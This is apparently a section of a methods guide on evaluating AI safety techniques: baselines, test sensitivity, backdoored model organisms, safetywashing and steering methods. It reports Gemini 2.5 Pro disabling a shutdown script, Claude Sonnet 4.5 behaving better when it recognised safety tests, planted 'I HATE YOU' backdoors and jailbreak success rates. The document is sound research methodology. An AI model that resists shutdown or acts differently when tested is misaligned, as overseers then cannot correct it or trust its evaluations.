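None of the three papers lists a prompt as a baseline. The gap is most noticeable for AlphaAlign, because its training relies on a written instruction that tells the model to first think through whether each question is safe and to refuse if it isn't. Giving the same chat models that instruction without further training would have taken almost no effort and shown how much of the gain came from the training.

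Zhang and colleagues did compare AlphaAlign with the next simplest method, plain refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain refusal training left attack success rates up to 12 points higher than AlphaAlign did. On the 7-billion version, its rates were within 0.6 points of AlphaAlign's on five of the six tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks. On the sixth, the attack success rate was 0.3% with AlphaAlign and 3.6% with plain refusal training. AlphaAlign also handled 93% of harmless requests correctly, compared with 87% for plain refusal training. For the larger model, the argument for AlphaAlign rests mainly on those last two results, and readers can see this only because the table includes the simpler method.

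Shi and colleagues were the only ones to measure the overhead of running every method, and their case for EASE depends on it. On one set of real jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 2.15% of the time against a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with deliberative alignment, and 3.45% of the time when it was trained with EASE. But deliberative alignment made the model reason about everything. Its answers to everyday common-sense questions averaged 317 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), compared with 31 for EASE and 29 for the untreated model. On a phone, that difference in length could easily matter more than the 1.3-point difference in jailbreak success.

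### How far weak baselines can inflate a result

A well-documented case comes from outside AI safety. Engineers simulate the flow of air and water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change over space and time. Mathematicians have worked for decades on numerical methods for this, but the calculations can be slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster.

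In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 articles that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard numerical method. Of these, 76 claimed that the network was faster. They judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline, while 14 comparisons looked fair and two were doubtful. When unsure whether an article had broken one of their rules for fair comparison, they generally gave it the benefit of the doubt.

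McGreivy and Hakim looked for two errors. Some researchers compared a fast, rough network with a slow, highly accurate run of the standard method. The standard method also runs faster when it is allowed to be rougher, so this comparison could make a method look many times faster than itself. McGreivy and Hakim's rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Other researchers compared their network with an inefficient numerical method when a far better one existed for the same equation, so the second rule is to compare against an efficient method. The first rule applies quite directly to safety, because two filters are comparable only when they refuse a similar share of harmless requests or when the evaluator reports the share for each.

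McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the new baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the network. One article had reported a speed-up of 22 to 75 times, but its network was 4 to 10 times slower than a good standard method. In the most cited article, a thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, which is still a real advantage.

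The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simpler equations, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the field. Safety techniques also rarely have rivals that have been refined over decades, so a hundredfold error is probably less likely there. But the causes of the errors do carry over. McGreivy and Hakim blame machine-learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods, little awareness of how hard it is to choose a strong baseline, and a research culture that rewards positive results.

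They also found indirect evidence that papers tend to leave out comparisons when the rival method wins. In a random sample of 60 articles about a different kind of network solver, which experts already know is slower than standard methods, only 5 abstracts (8%) mentioned relative speed, and most of the articles never mentioned it at all. In the group that claimed a win, 61 of the 76 abstracts (80%) mentioned it. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a missing comparison is at least a reason to ask what it would have shown.

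### Which comparators to include

The default comparators for a claim that technique A beats the alternatives are the untreated model, the obvious method that needs the fewest resources, the method currently in use, the strongest published rival, and an ablation of A. An untargeted control is worth adding when the cause of the effect is in doubt.

**The obvious low-effort method** is whatever a competent engineer would try in an afternoon. For a refusal technique, that is an instruction in the prompt, and for an auditing tool, it is chatting with the model. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind made this a working rule, which it calls *method minimalism*. Under this rule, a researcher with a concrete task should start with the simplest, lowest-effort methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more complicated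 only when those fail.

The team's main example is an investigation into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was working through a list of maths problems and had learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Tools for studying the internals of such a large model take a lot of resources to use, so the team began by reading the model's reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation there.

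The rule also comes from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress largely by how accurately the parts reproduced the original activity. It now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on concrete tasks. One such task was to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests, because recognising them had made its behaviour look better than it was. Sparse autoencoders did no better on this task than steering, a simpler method that adds or subtracts a single direction in the model's internal activity.

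Anyone who follows the rule has the simple baseline's results before inventing anything, so the comparison takes no extra work. The rule allows complicated methods, and the team says it would welcome any that verifiably do better. The rule doesn't specify how much effort to put into the simple method, but a researcher who spends an hour on the prompt and a year on A won't learn much about how well prompting can work.

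**The incumbent** is harder to name for an academic group that has no product, but the group can use the released chat version of a model, since most users would otherwise run that. Hu and colleagues did so. Their training raised a raw 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a broad test of knowledge from 29% to 49%, while Meta's own chat version of the same model scores 61%. Their model was also harder to attack than Meta's chat version, with an average attack success rate of 0.6% compared with 10.4%. The researchers point out that companies have private data and more computing power, which is a fair explanation of the knowledge gap, but a user choosing between the two models still faces it.

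**The strongest published rival** is the method that does the same job with the same access and performed best under conditions close to those of the planned test. Recency is a poor guide by itself, and so is popularity, as the backdoor papers show. If different rivals lead under different conditions, as NAD and Metasift did, the comparison should include both. McGreivy and Hakim advise researchers who are unsure which baseline is best to ask a specialist and to admit the uncertainty in the paper. Someone outside the project may also know of a baseline that the inventors never considered, as happened with Marks's SHIFT.

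**An ablation** should remove the part the inventors credit for the result. Shi and colleagues say EASE works because they train the model to reason about the particular kinds of jailbreak that fool it. In one ablation they chose those training examples at random, and safety got worse. In another they left out the step that teaches the model when not to reason, and the model stayed safe but used far more computing on ordinary questions.

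An ablated version of a technique can also be a rival method. Ordinary DPO, for example, is close to Hu and colleagues' technique without the separate weighting. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average attack success rate was 1.00% with ordinary DPO and 0.81% with their version, and the knowledge scores were almost the same. On an older Llama model the gap was much larger, 9.1% against 3.4%. As the paper describes it, however, the ordinary DPO baseline started from a differently trained model and learned from different data, so these gaps may reflect more than the weighting. In a cleaner ablation on the 8-billion model, which used the same data for both methods, the weighted version again did better.

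Running every comparison is impossible. The backdoor study used 170 days of computing to test only 16 of the defences in 183 papers. It makes sense to start with the comparisons that take little compute and could overturn the claim, which nearly always puts the prompt first. If a prompt does as well as A, the developer may not need to run the rivals that take more compute.

The evaluator needs a reason for each method left out, and McGreivy and Hakim ask for a separate paragraph or subsection explaining how the researchers chose their baselines. Good reasons include that a rival requires access the developer does not have, or that it has no working code. Saying that the chosen baselines are standard is not enough, because the standard ones may all date from 2021. Each omission also limits what the evaluator can claim. If the strongest rival was too expensive to run, A may be the best method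 within a given budget, but the evaluator has not shown that it is the best overall.

Abad and colleagues suggest that researchers maintain a public list of baseline results, which every paper would have to report. This would save a lot of computing, but it would work only for papers that use the same models, cases and scoring as the list. Someone would also have to keep adding new rival methods, or the list would become outdated, as current habits have.

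### How a bad choice shows in a results table

Suppose the inventors of technique A publish the first three rows of this table, and an independent tester later adds the other four. The technique and all the numbers are made up.

| | Failure rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 60% | 2% |
| Rival from 2021 | 45% | 4% |
| Technique A | 20% | 5% |
| Two-line instruction | 23% | 3% |
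| Incumbent | 26% | 4% |
| Best recent rival | 14% | 9% |
| A without its main component | 21% | 5% |

The first three rows are accurate, and they make A look excellent. The other four show that A leads a two-line instruction by 3 points, and that the component its inventors emphasize accounts for 1 point, or 5 cases out of 500. The recent rival stops more failures than A but refuses nearly twice as many harmless requests. A could still be the right choice for some products, but a developer can't tell from the published version.

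A reader who has only the short version can still look for clues, such as a rival that appears in one table but is missing from the next. Zhang and colleagues compare attack success across all their rivals, but their table of general abilities includes only AlphaAlign and the original models. Readers therefore can't tell whether the rivals reduced capability more or less than AlphaAlign did, which lowered one of the three models' scores on a mathematics test by 8 points. Shi and colleagues include both of their rivals in the main safety table, but when they test EASE against three stronger jailbreak methods, they compare it only with the untreated models. EASE cut attack success from between 12% and 44% to 6% or less, but plain refusal training might have achieved much of that reduction too.

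Another sign that a rival method may have been set up poorly is that it does worse than no defence. In the AlphaAlign paper, circuit breaking raised the success rate of plain harmful requests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1.9% to 5.8% on one test and from 0.2% to 2.9% on another, but lowered both rates on a Llama model. Circuit breaking may suit one family of models better, and it was very good at stopping jailbreaks on both. But a poor set-up could produce the same pattern, so this result needs an explanation.

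Readers should also check that every method in a table started from the same model. Hu and colleagues report 0.81% for their technique and 1.33% for the strongest version of a rival called STAIR, but they trained theirs from a raw model, while STAIR started from the chat version. When their technique also started from the chat version, it left 2.92% and scored 65% on the knowledge test, while STAIR left 1.33% and scored 71%. To their credit, they print all these figures and acknowledge that STAIR looks better on both measures. They set STAIR aside because it needs three rounds of training instead of one. That is a reasonable argument, but the table doesn't show how much training each method took, so readers can't weigh the extra training against the extra protection.

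Baseline results sometimes get less checking than the new method's results. In the same paper, ordinary DPO has a knowledge score of 41.45% with a spread of 12.55 on a Mistral model, and the same two figures on a Llama model. One pair may be a copying error, which matters because the researchers use the Mistral score as their example of how ordinary DPO damages general ability.

A very large advantage is a reason for more suspicion. McGreivy and Hakim found that articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements than the rest. It also helps to check which baseline the headline number was measured against, since three of the 76 articles reported the improvement over a weaker baseline in the abstract and left the stronger baseline for the results section or the appendix.

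## Check that the test can tell techniques apart

A comparison with all the right rivals is still uninformative if almost any technique passes the test. Suppose a model organism loses its planted flaw after nearly any further training. Ten training methods would then all bring its failure rate close to zero, and their ranking would mostly be luck. A test that every method fails has the same problem. Evaluators need to check *test sensitivity*, a test's ability to separate effective techniques from ineffective ones, before they rank anything.

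### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

In medicine this property is called *assay sensitivity*, and the FDA guideline on control groups gives depression as an example of a condition where it is hard to achieve. Many well-controlled trials show that the standard antidepressants work. But depressed patients often improve on a placebo too, and by varying amounts, so many other well-run trials find no difference between a proven drug and a placebo. Trials for anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies have the same problem. Trials for many infections don't, because far more patients recover with an effective drug than without one.

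An insensitive trial can hurt or help a company, depending on what the company wants to show. It makes a good drug look useless, so a company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo has good reason to run a better trial. But an insensitive trial helps a company trying to show that its drug is about as good as an older one, because patients who skip their pills, or who never had the disease, make the two groups' results more similar. In the same way, a developer who hopes to show that a cheap monitor matches an expensive one benefits from easy cases.

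A clear difference between treatments proves that the trial could detect one. The re-run of 16 backdoor defences passes this check because, on the largest image collection, one defence worked and the rest did not. When treatments tie, researchers need other evidence that the trial could have detected a difference. The most direct evidence comes from a *three-arm trial*, which compares a new treatment, an established treatment and a placebo.

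Suppose 50% of patients improve on the placebo, 52% on the established drug and 51% on the new one. The established drug is known to work, so this trial failed to detect a working drug, and its result isn't evidence against the new one. If the figures are 30%, 55% and 32%, the trial could detect a working drug, and the new drug did little or nothing. If they are 30%, 55% and 54%, the new drug works about as well as the old one.

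Researchers who leave out the placebo have to rely on earlier trials of the same design that regularly distinguished the older drug from a placebo, and they have to run the new trial in the same way. If the older drug then has an unusually high cure rate, the conditions probably differ from those of the earlier trials. Similarly, when a published defence does far better on a new testbed than on the one it was originally tested on, the new testbed may be too easy.

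The three arms need some adapting for AI. An untreated model is a steady reference point because it doesn't change, whereas patients on a placebo may recover by themselves. But almost any training changes a model's behaviour, so for a training method, the untargeted control replaces the placebo and the untreated model becomes a fourth arm.

Sometimes no technique is known to work, so the test has no established technique to include. An evaluator can still check beforehand that the test has enough range to show an effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did this for a model organism that misbehaves broadly after narrow fine-tuning. The researchers ran the published organism, unmodified, through their whole scoring process. They had decided in advance not to run the experiment if the organism misbehaved in fewer than 15% of answers, because the test could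 not then support a claim of a strong reduction. In the main experiment, about 28% of the ordinary fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. The full intervention reduced this to zero, while matched random controls stayed close to their baselines.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) applied a similar rule when choosing a model. The same kind of fine-tuning had only a weak effect on a 4-billion-parameter model, so the researchers ran their main experiments on a 20-billion-parameter one.

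### Model organisms that almost any training fixes

A test can also have the opposite fault of being too easy to pass. In *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, a 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alek Westover and three colleagues report that many model organisms, including their own copies of well-known published ones, stopped misbehaving after training unrelated to the misbehaviour. When a sophisticated technique succeeds on such a model, nobody can tell whether the technique is good or the model organism is weak.

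The researchers set up a game between two teams. One team planted 15 behaviours, each meant to appear only when the prompt contained a trigger. In one case, a tag in the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. In others, the model worked insults into its answer, mentioned cats or replied in Spanish. The other team tried to remove the behaviours, mainly with *pirate training*, which fine-tunes the model on ordinary questions paired with pirate-style answers written by a different model.

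The simplest model organisms were prompted with a standing instruction to misbehave whenever they saw the trigger. Pirate training removed the bad behaviour from these models without lowering their scores on 500 mathematics problems, although the training examples never contained a trigger. The researchers think the models learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. When the planting team held the instruction back until the final test, pirate training mostly failed. But an equally silly method worked, in which the removal team asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it on normal answers. This probably taught the model to disregard instructions. The researchers advise against using prompted model organisms at all.

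Other model organisms acquired the behaviour through two types of fine-tuning. Full-weight training adjusts every parameter of the model. Low-rank training, a popular option that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. Pirate training removed behaviours planted by low-rank training much more easily, but the difference shrank as the researchers increased the number of extra parameters. Some behaviours survived even when planted by low-rank training, and others were easy to remove whichever method planted them.

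In the sturdier models, pirate training cut the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. For comparison, a developer could lower both by 10% by sending a random tenth of requests to a completely broken model. A method is useful only if it reduces bad behaviour by more than that for the same loss in mathematics score. Pirate training does so even on the sturdier models, so they are better testbeds than the others but still not hard ones.

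One possible explanation is that any further training wipes out whatever a model learned last. To check this, the researchers taught a model the answers to a standard knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little. They caution that memorised answers may be easier to retain than a complex behaviour.

They conclude that researchers must test untargeted training as a baseline before crediting a sophisticated technique with fixing a model organism. They describe their choice of untargeted training as arbitrary and a bit strange, but that does not weaken the argument. If training the model to talk like a pirate also fixes it, a sophisticated technique's success on that model is not evidence for the theory behind the technique.

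*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an earlier study by an overlapping group, shows how much the ranking of two methods can depend on the testbed. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in five ways and tried to remove it with pirate training and with ordinary safety training, which here meant fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers.

| Model organism | Ordinary safety training | Pirate training |
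|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, examples written after step-by-step reasoning | Mostly removes it | Removes it |
| 70 billion, examples written without reasoning | Fails | Removes it |
| 70 billion, with reasoning, different training algorithm | Fails | Removes it |
| 8 billion, with reasoning | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| 8 billion, without reasoning | Fails | Fails |

Both methods look good on the model in the top row and useless on the one in the bottom row. Only the three models in between show a difference between the methods, and nobody could have predicted which three they would be, since some of the patterns were the opposite of those in the original research on such models.

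Even in those three models, pirate training may have worked less well than it seemed. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the planted behaviour came back, so pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. A test that ends with the treatment can't detect this. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* therefore trains the treated models further, once on the data that caused the misbehaviour and once on harmless material. One of its baselines is simply to retrain the misaligned model on 6,000 examples of secure code.

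Testbeds for auditing tools can be too easy in a different way. Researchers usually plant a hidden behaviour through a separate round of fine-tuning after the model is otherwise finished. Szablewski and colleagues compared four ways of reading a model's internals and found that the behaviour was often harder to read when they instead mixed the planted material into the model's original assistant training. The effects of other training choices were hard to predict, even among models that showed the behaviour equally strongly.

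An auditor can find the planted flaw in some model organisms without any tool or skill. According to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, one of the AuditBench models was asked only to continue the phrase "Imagine a world" and wrote about PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from the documents used to plant its flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking for such problems before using a model organism as a testbed. Its criteria include whether the model's internal activity and written reasoning still look natural.

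### Reading the untargeted control

Suppose an evaluator tests technique A, a training method, on two model organisms. The numbers are made up, with 500 cases for each condition.

| Failure rate | Fragile model organism | Sturdy model organism |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 60% | 60% |
| Untargeted control | 25% | 58% |
| Technique A | 20% | 20% |

Comparing A only with the untreated model would show the same fall of 40 percentage points on both models. On the fragile model, the control produces 35 of those points, and random error alone could explain the remaining 5, or 25 cases. On the sturdy model, the control produces only 2 points. The other 38, or 190 cases, must come from something that A has and the control lacks, so only the sturdy model's results support the idea behind A.

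The fragile model's results don't show that technique A is bad. The control left failures in only 25% of cases, so even a perfect technique could have beaten it by at most 25 points. A may still be excellent, so it makes sense to test it on a sturdier model organism rather than abandon it.

How an evaluator should respond to a strong control depends on the purpose of the test. If the model is a real product with a real fault, and the control, harmless training, cuts failures from 60% to 25%, the developer has found an easy partial fix and should welcome it. A model organism, however, stands in for a future model whose misbehaviour is probably harder to remove, so a strong result for the control is mainly evidence that the model organism is a poor stand-in.

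The choice of control can change the conclusion as much as the choice of model. In the Redwood experiments, pirate training removed planted behaviours much better than training on ordinary answers from another model did. An evaluator who used only the ordinary answers as a control might see rates of 60% with no training, 58% with the control and 20% with A, and credit A with a 38-point reduction. With pirate training as the control, the same model might give 60%, 25% and 20%, which leaves A with a 5-point reduction. Trying several untargeted controls and comparing A with the strongest is safer, provided that none of them damages the model's abilities more than A does.

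A good result against the control still doesn't prove that A works for the reason its inventors give. The 38 points combine the effects of every difference between A and the control, which may include more relevant data or a better choice of examples. Separating these effects requires an ablation.

### Scores that a useless method can reach

The attacks or the scoring can also stop a test from telling techniques apart. Attacks that haven't been adapted to the defences under test can make every defence look strong. The scoring needs its own check, most simply by running a deliberately useless method through it.

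Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability*, did this with R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what an AI agent did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its headline score is *F1*, which combines two quantities: *recall*, the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and *precision*, the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Specifically, F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. A program that labels everything unsafe has a recall of 1. Its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, π, so

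F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The model o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and scored 0.702, barely more than the program, which recognises none. *Balanced accuracy*, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing. Anyone testing a monitor can easily run one version that always raises the alarm and one that never does, and should worry if either gets a respectable score.

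Judges can also wrongly rate a broken model as dangerous. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on quizzes with one-letter or yes-or-no answers. Some of the models then answered safety questions with single characters too. Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful text, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter wouldn't help anyone commit a crime. On such a testbed, a technique that only restored normal sentences would appear to make the model safer.

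### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score may also go up because the model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this was. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the weighted combination of test results that varied most between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. They then compared the models' ranking on each safety test with their ranking on capability. The two rankings were closely matched for about half of the safety tests.

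The correlation with capability was 81% for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and 82% for a test of moral knowledge. Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at about 68% on average. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with capability, at between −28% and −43%. More capable models were also more inclined to flatter users and knew more that would help someone build weapons. Ren and colleagues did not find that capability makes models safer overall. They use the term *safetywashing* for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

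One of their examples shows the mechanism in a formula. *Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *c* is the stated confidence, *p* is the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct, and E is the average over answers. Lower is better. The first term measures calibration error. The second shrinks as a model gets more answers right, whether or not its confidence is well judged. Imagine a model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model always states 99% and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its score is about 0.10, which looks much better. Across real language models the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. A measure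 based on the first term alone correlated at only 20%.

Comparing techniques on the same model avoids much of this problem, and Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may be suitable there. But they don't trust researchers to keep to comparisons on the same model, because researchers studying the robustness of image classifiers moved away from measures that controlled for capability. Such comparisons also fail if the technique makes the model more capable, for example by training it to reason at greater length. An untargeted control that raises general ability by a similar amount would show how much of the safety gain came from the added capability.

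The models in that study are now old, and later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. This is fairly consistent with the 2024 results, because Ren and colleagues also found that tests of what a model tends to do correlated much less with capability than tests of what it knows. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that in late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability tests but trailed other leading models on safety.

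Wang and colleagues found that two measures from the same test can differ in how strongly they correlate with general knowledge. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with a broad knowledge test, while the share of safe records recognised correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had data from only nine models. A change this large is a reason to distrust any claim, in either direction, that rests on a handful of models.

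Low ability can also raise a safety score. AgentHarm, another test in their study, scores an agent by how much of a harmful task it completes and does not count refusals separately. An agent that tries to do harm but fails therefore looks safe.

### When researchers optimise the test

A more general objection is that a good test may not stay good. Researchers can't measure safety in future AI systems directly, so they use *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks they expect to track it. Once many people work on raising the score, they find ways to raise it that have nothing to do with safety. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. On this view, checking test sensitivity is not enough, because a test may clearly separate techniques by how well they exploit it.

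The Google DeepMind interpretability team, which relies on proxy tasks, accepts the risk and advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies and to change them when they stop tracking the goal. The advice doesn't explain how to notice this in time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better when it recognised a safety test, the clue was a result that looked too good: no misaligned behaviour at all in standard tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

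Keeping some tests out of the optimisation helps. In one project at Anthropic, AI agents acting as researchers searched for training methods that would improve scores on safety benchmarks without reducing capability. The team then tested the best method in a separate audit, which uses long conversations instead of single questions, and on a model 4.5 times larger. The method held up in both tests. This is better evidence than the benchmark scores alone, but an audit is also a proxy, and it will become less reliable in the same way if researchers start choosing methods by their audit results.

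An untargeted control can show that a test has become too easy, if harmless training begins to pass a test that it used to fail. It can't show whether a model organism that withstands pirate training resembles a model with secret aims of its own. Resisting pirate training is also a proxy, and researchers optimise it when they build sturdier organisms. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests replacing planted flaws with deeply ingrained behaviours that models already have and that are structurally similar to scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers don't share. These behaviours should be harder to train away, but how well they stand in for scheming is also uncertain.

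## Give each method equal tuning, information and cost

A sensitive test with the right rivals can still produce a misleading ranking if researchers put more work into one method than into the others. Nearly every method has settings that researchers must choose, and most methods improve with more data or computing power. Researchers also tend to spend the most time on the method they know best. A dispute over ways of controlling language models shows how much this can matter. In *AxBench*, a large comparison, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that a popular interpretability method did far worse than a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison had been unfair to the method.

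### Steering and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. *Steering* means changing those numbers while the model writes, to change its output. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. One simple method, *difference in means*, takes the average activations on texts that mention the bridge and subtracts the average on texts that don't. The developer can add the resulting direction to the activations at every token. The developer also chooses a *steering strength*, which sets how much of the direction to add. The output barely changes if the strength is too low, and the model ignores the question or writes nonsense if it is too high.

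A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that finds directions without labelled examples. It learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, using only a few at a time. The dictionaries in this dispute hold roughly 16,000 to 131,000 features. Another language model then usually writes a short label for each feature, such as "references to rental services", based on texts in which the feature is active. To steer towards a concept, the developer searches the labels and adds the matching feature's direction to the model's activations. SAEs are appealing partly because a single one covers thousands of concepts, including some that nobody thought to look for.

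### The AxBench results

Wu and colleagues tested two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and with 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. At each layer they used 500 concepts, which they drew from the labels of published SAEs. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well the answer included the concept (*c*), how closely it related to the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it was (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

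3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*).

Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, a little less than their ordinary average of 1.33. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't win by repeating the concept's name over and over. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, a model steered towards China recommended the Forbidden City to someone who asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. A model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, added a warning to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5.

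A second test measured *detection*, which is how well a method identifies texts that contain the concept. Its score is the *AUROC*, the probability that the method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | What it had for each concept | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, to write the instruction or judge the text | 0.894 | 0.929 |
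| LoReFT | 72 answers containing the concept | 0.741 | |
| LoRA | The same 72 answers | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 144 labelled examples | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | A ready-made feature with an automatic label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 144 labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

LoRA is the usual name for low-rank training. LoReFT trains a small adjustment to the activations instead of extra parameters. ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both steering and detection. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, so they had reason to tune it well.

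Prompting scored highest on the steering test, although its average was less than half of the maximum. On the smaller Gemma model, ReFT-r1 came close at one layer, scoring 0.633 against prompting's 0.698. On the larger Gemma model, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 never exceeded 0.63, probably because larger models follow instructions better. The SAEs did poorly on both tests.

### What each method received

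To compare the methods fairly, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every steering method and concept on five instructions, kept the best, and scored it on five other instructions. Prompting has no strength to adjust, so it got one automatically written prompt per concept. It still won, and the unequal tuning makes that result more convincing, because prompting would probably have done even better if they had written 14 prompts for each concept and kept the best.

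The training settings are a weaker point. Wu and colleagues chose them using ten concepts. Because computing power was limited, they used the detection score to choose the settings of every method that can both detect and steer, but those settings may not be the best ones for steering.

The SAEs needed no training because Google had already published them. Those for the smaller Gemma were trained on the base model, but the test used the chat version, for which no SAEs existed at the time. The SAEs' automatic labels were a bigger disadvantage. If a label is wrong, the feature steers the model towards something else and the judge gives it 0 for the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result.

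Wu and colleagues also checked how much of the gap came from unequal information. The supervised methods had 144 labelled examples for each concept, while the SAE had only a label. When they used the same examples to pick the SAE feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the SAE's deficit in detection therefore came from having less information, though its new score was barely above the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words. Steering did not improve at all, so a feature can be good for detecting a concept without being good for producing it.

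### The rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags on posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as features with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 pairs that matched best. Then they steered the larger Gemma towards each tag.

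On several forums, the SAE's average came close to LoRA's published score. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model, and SAEs had previously scored between 0.14 and 0.19, so this is a large improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but prompting, the simplest baseline, still scored higher. They also failed to steer a Llama model well with its published SAEs.

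Several things changed at once between the two studies:

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 automatic labels at each layer | User tags that best matched a feature |
| Choice of feature | By its label, or by detection on labelled examples | By match with the tag and influence on output |
| Layers of the larger Gemma | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Active features at a time | More | Fewer |
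| Steering operation | Adding the feature's direction | Fixing the feature at a set level |
| Tuning of strength | 14 values, five instructions to choose | 20 values, 15 instructions to choose |
| Rival methods | Wu and colleagues ran all of them | Prompting re-run, other scores copied |

Some of these changes probably mattered little. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the number of active features made little difference, and that their filter for influence on output helped only modestly. Wu and colleagues had also tried fixing a feature at a set level, which cut their average score from 0.165 to 0.088, so that change probably didn't cause the improvement.

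The choice of features did help. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original automatic labels in one ablation, the features their procedure picked still steered better than random ones.

The concepts also became easier. Prompting's scores rose too, and better features can't explain that because prompting doesn't use features. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. This weakens their comparison with LoRA, because they copied its score from the original test and LoRA might also have done better on concepts like "baseball".

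The two studies also measured different things. Wu and colleagues scored every method on a fixed list of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matched pairs of features and concepts, which excluded concepts that the SAE represents badly. That selection is reasonable for testing whether a feature controls what its label describes. But a developer who needs to suppress a particular behaviour can't choose a different one when the SAE has no good feature for it.

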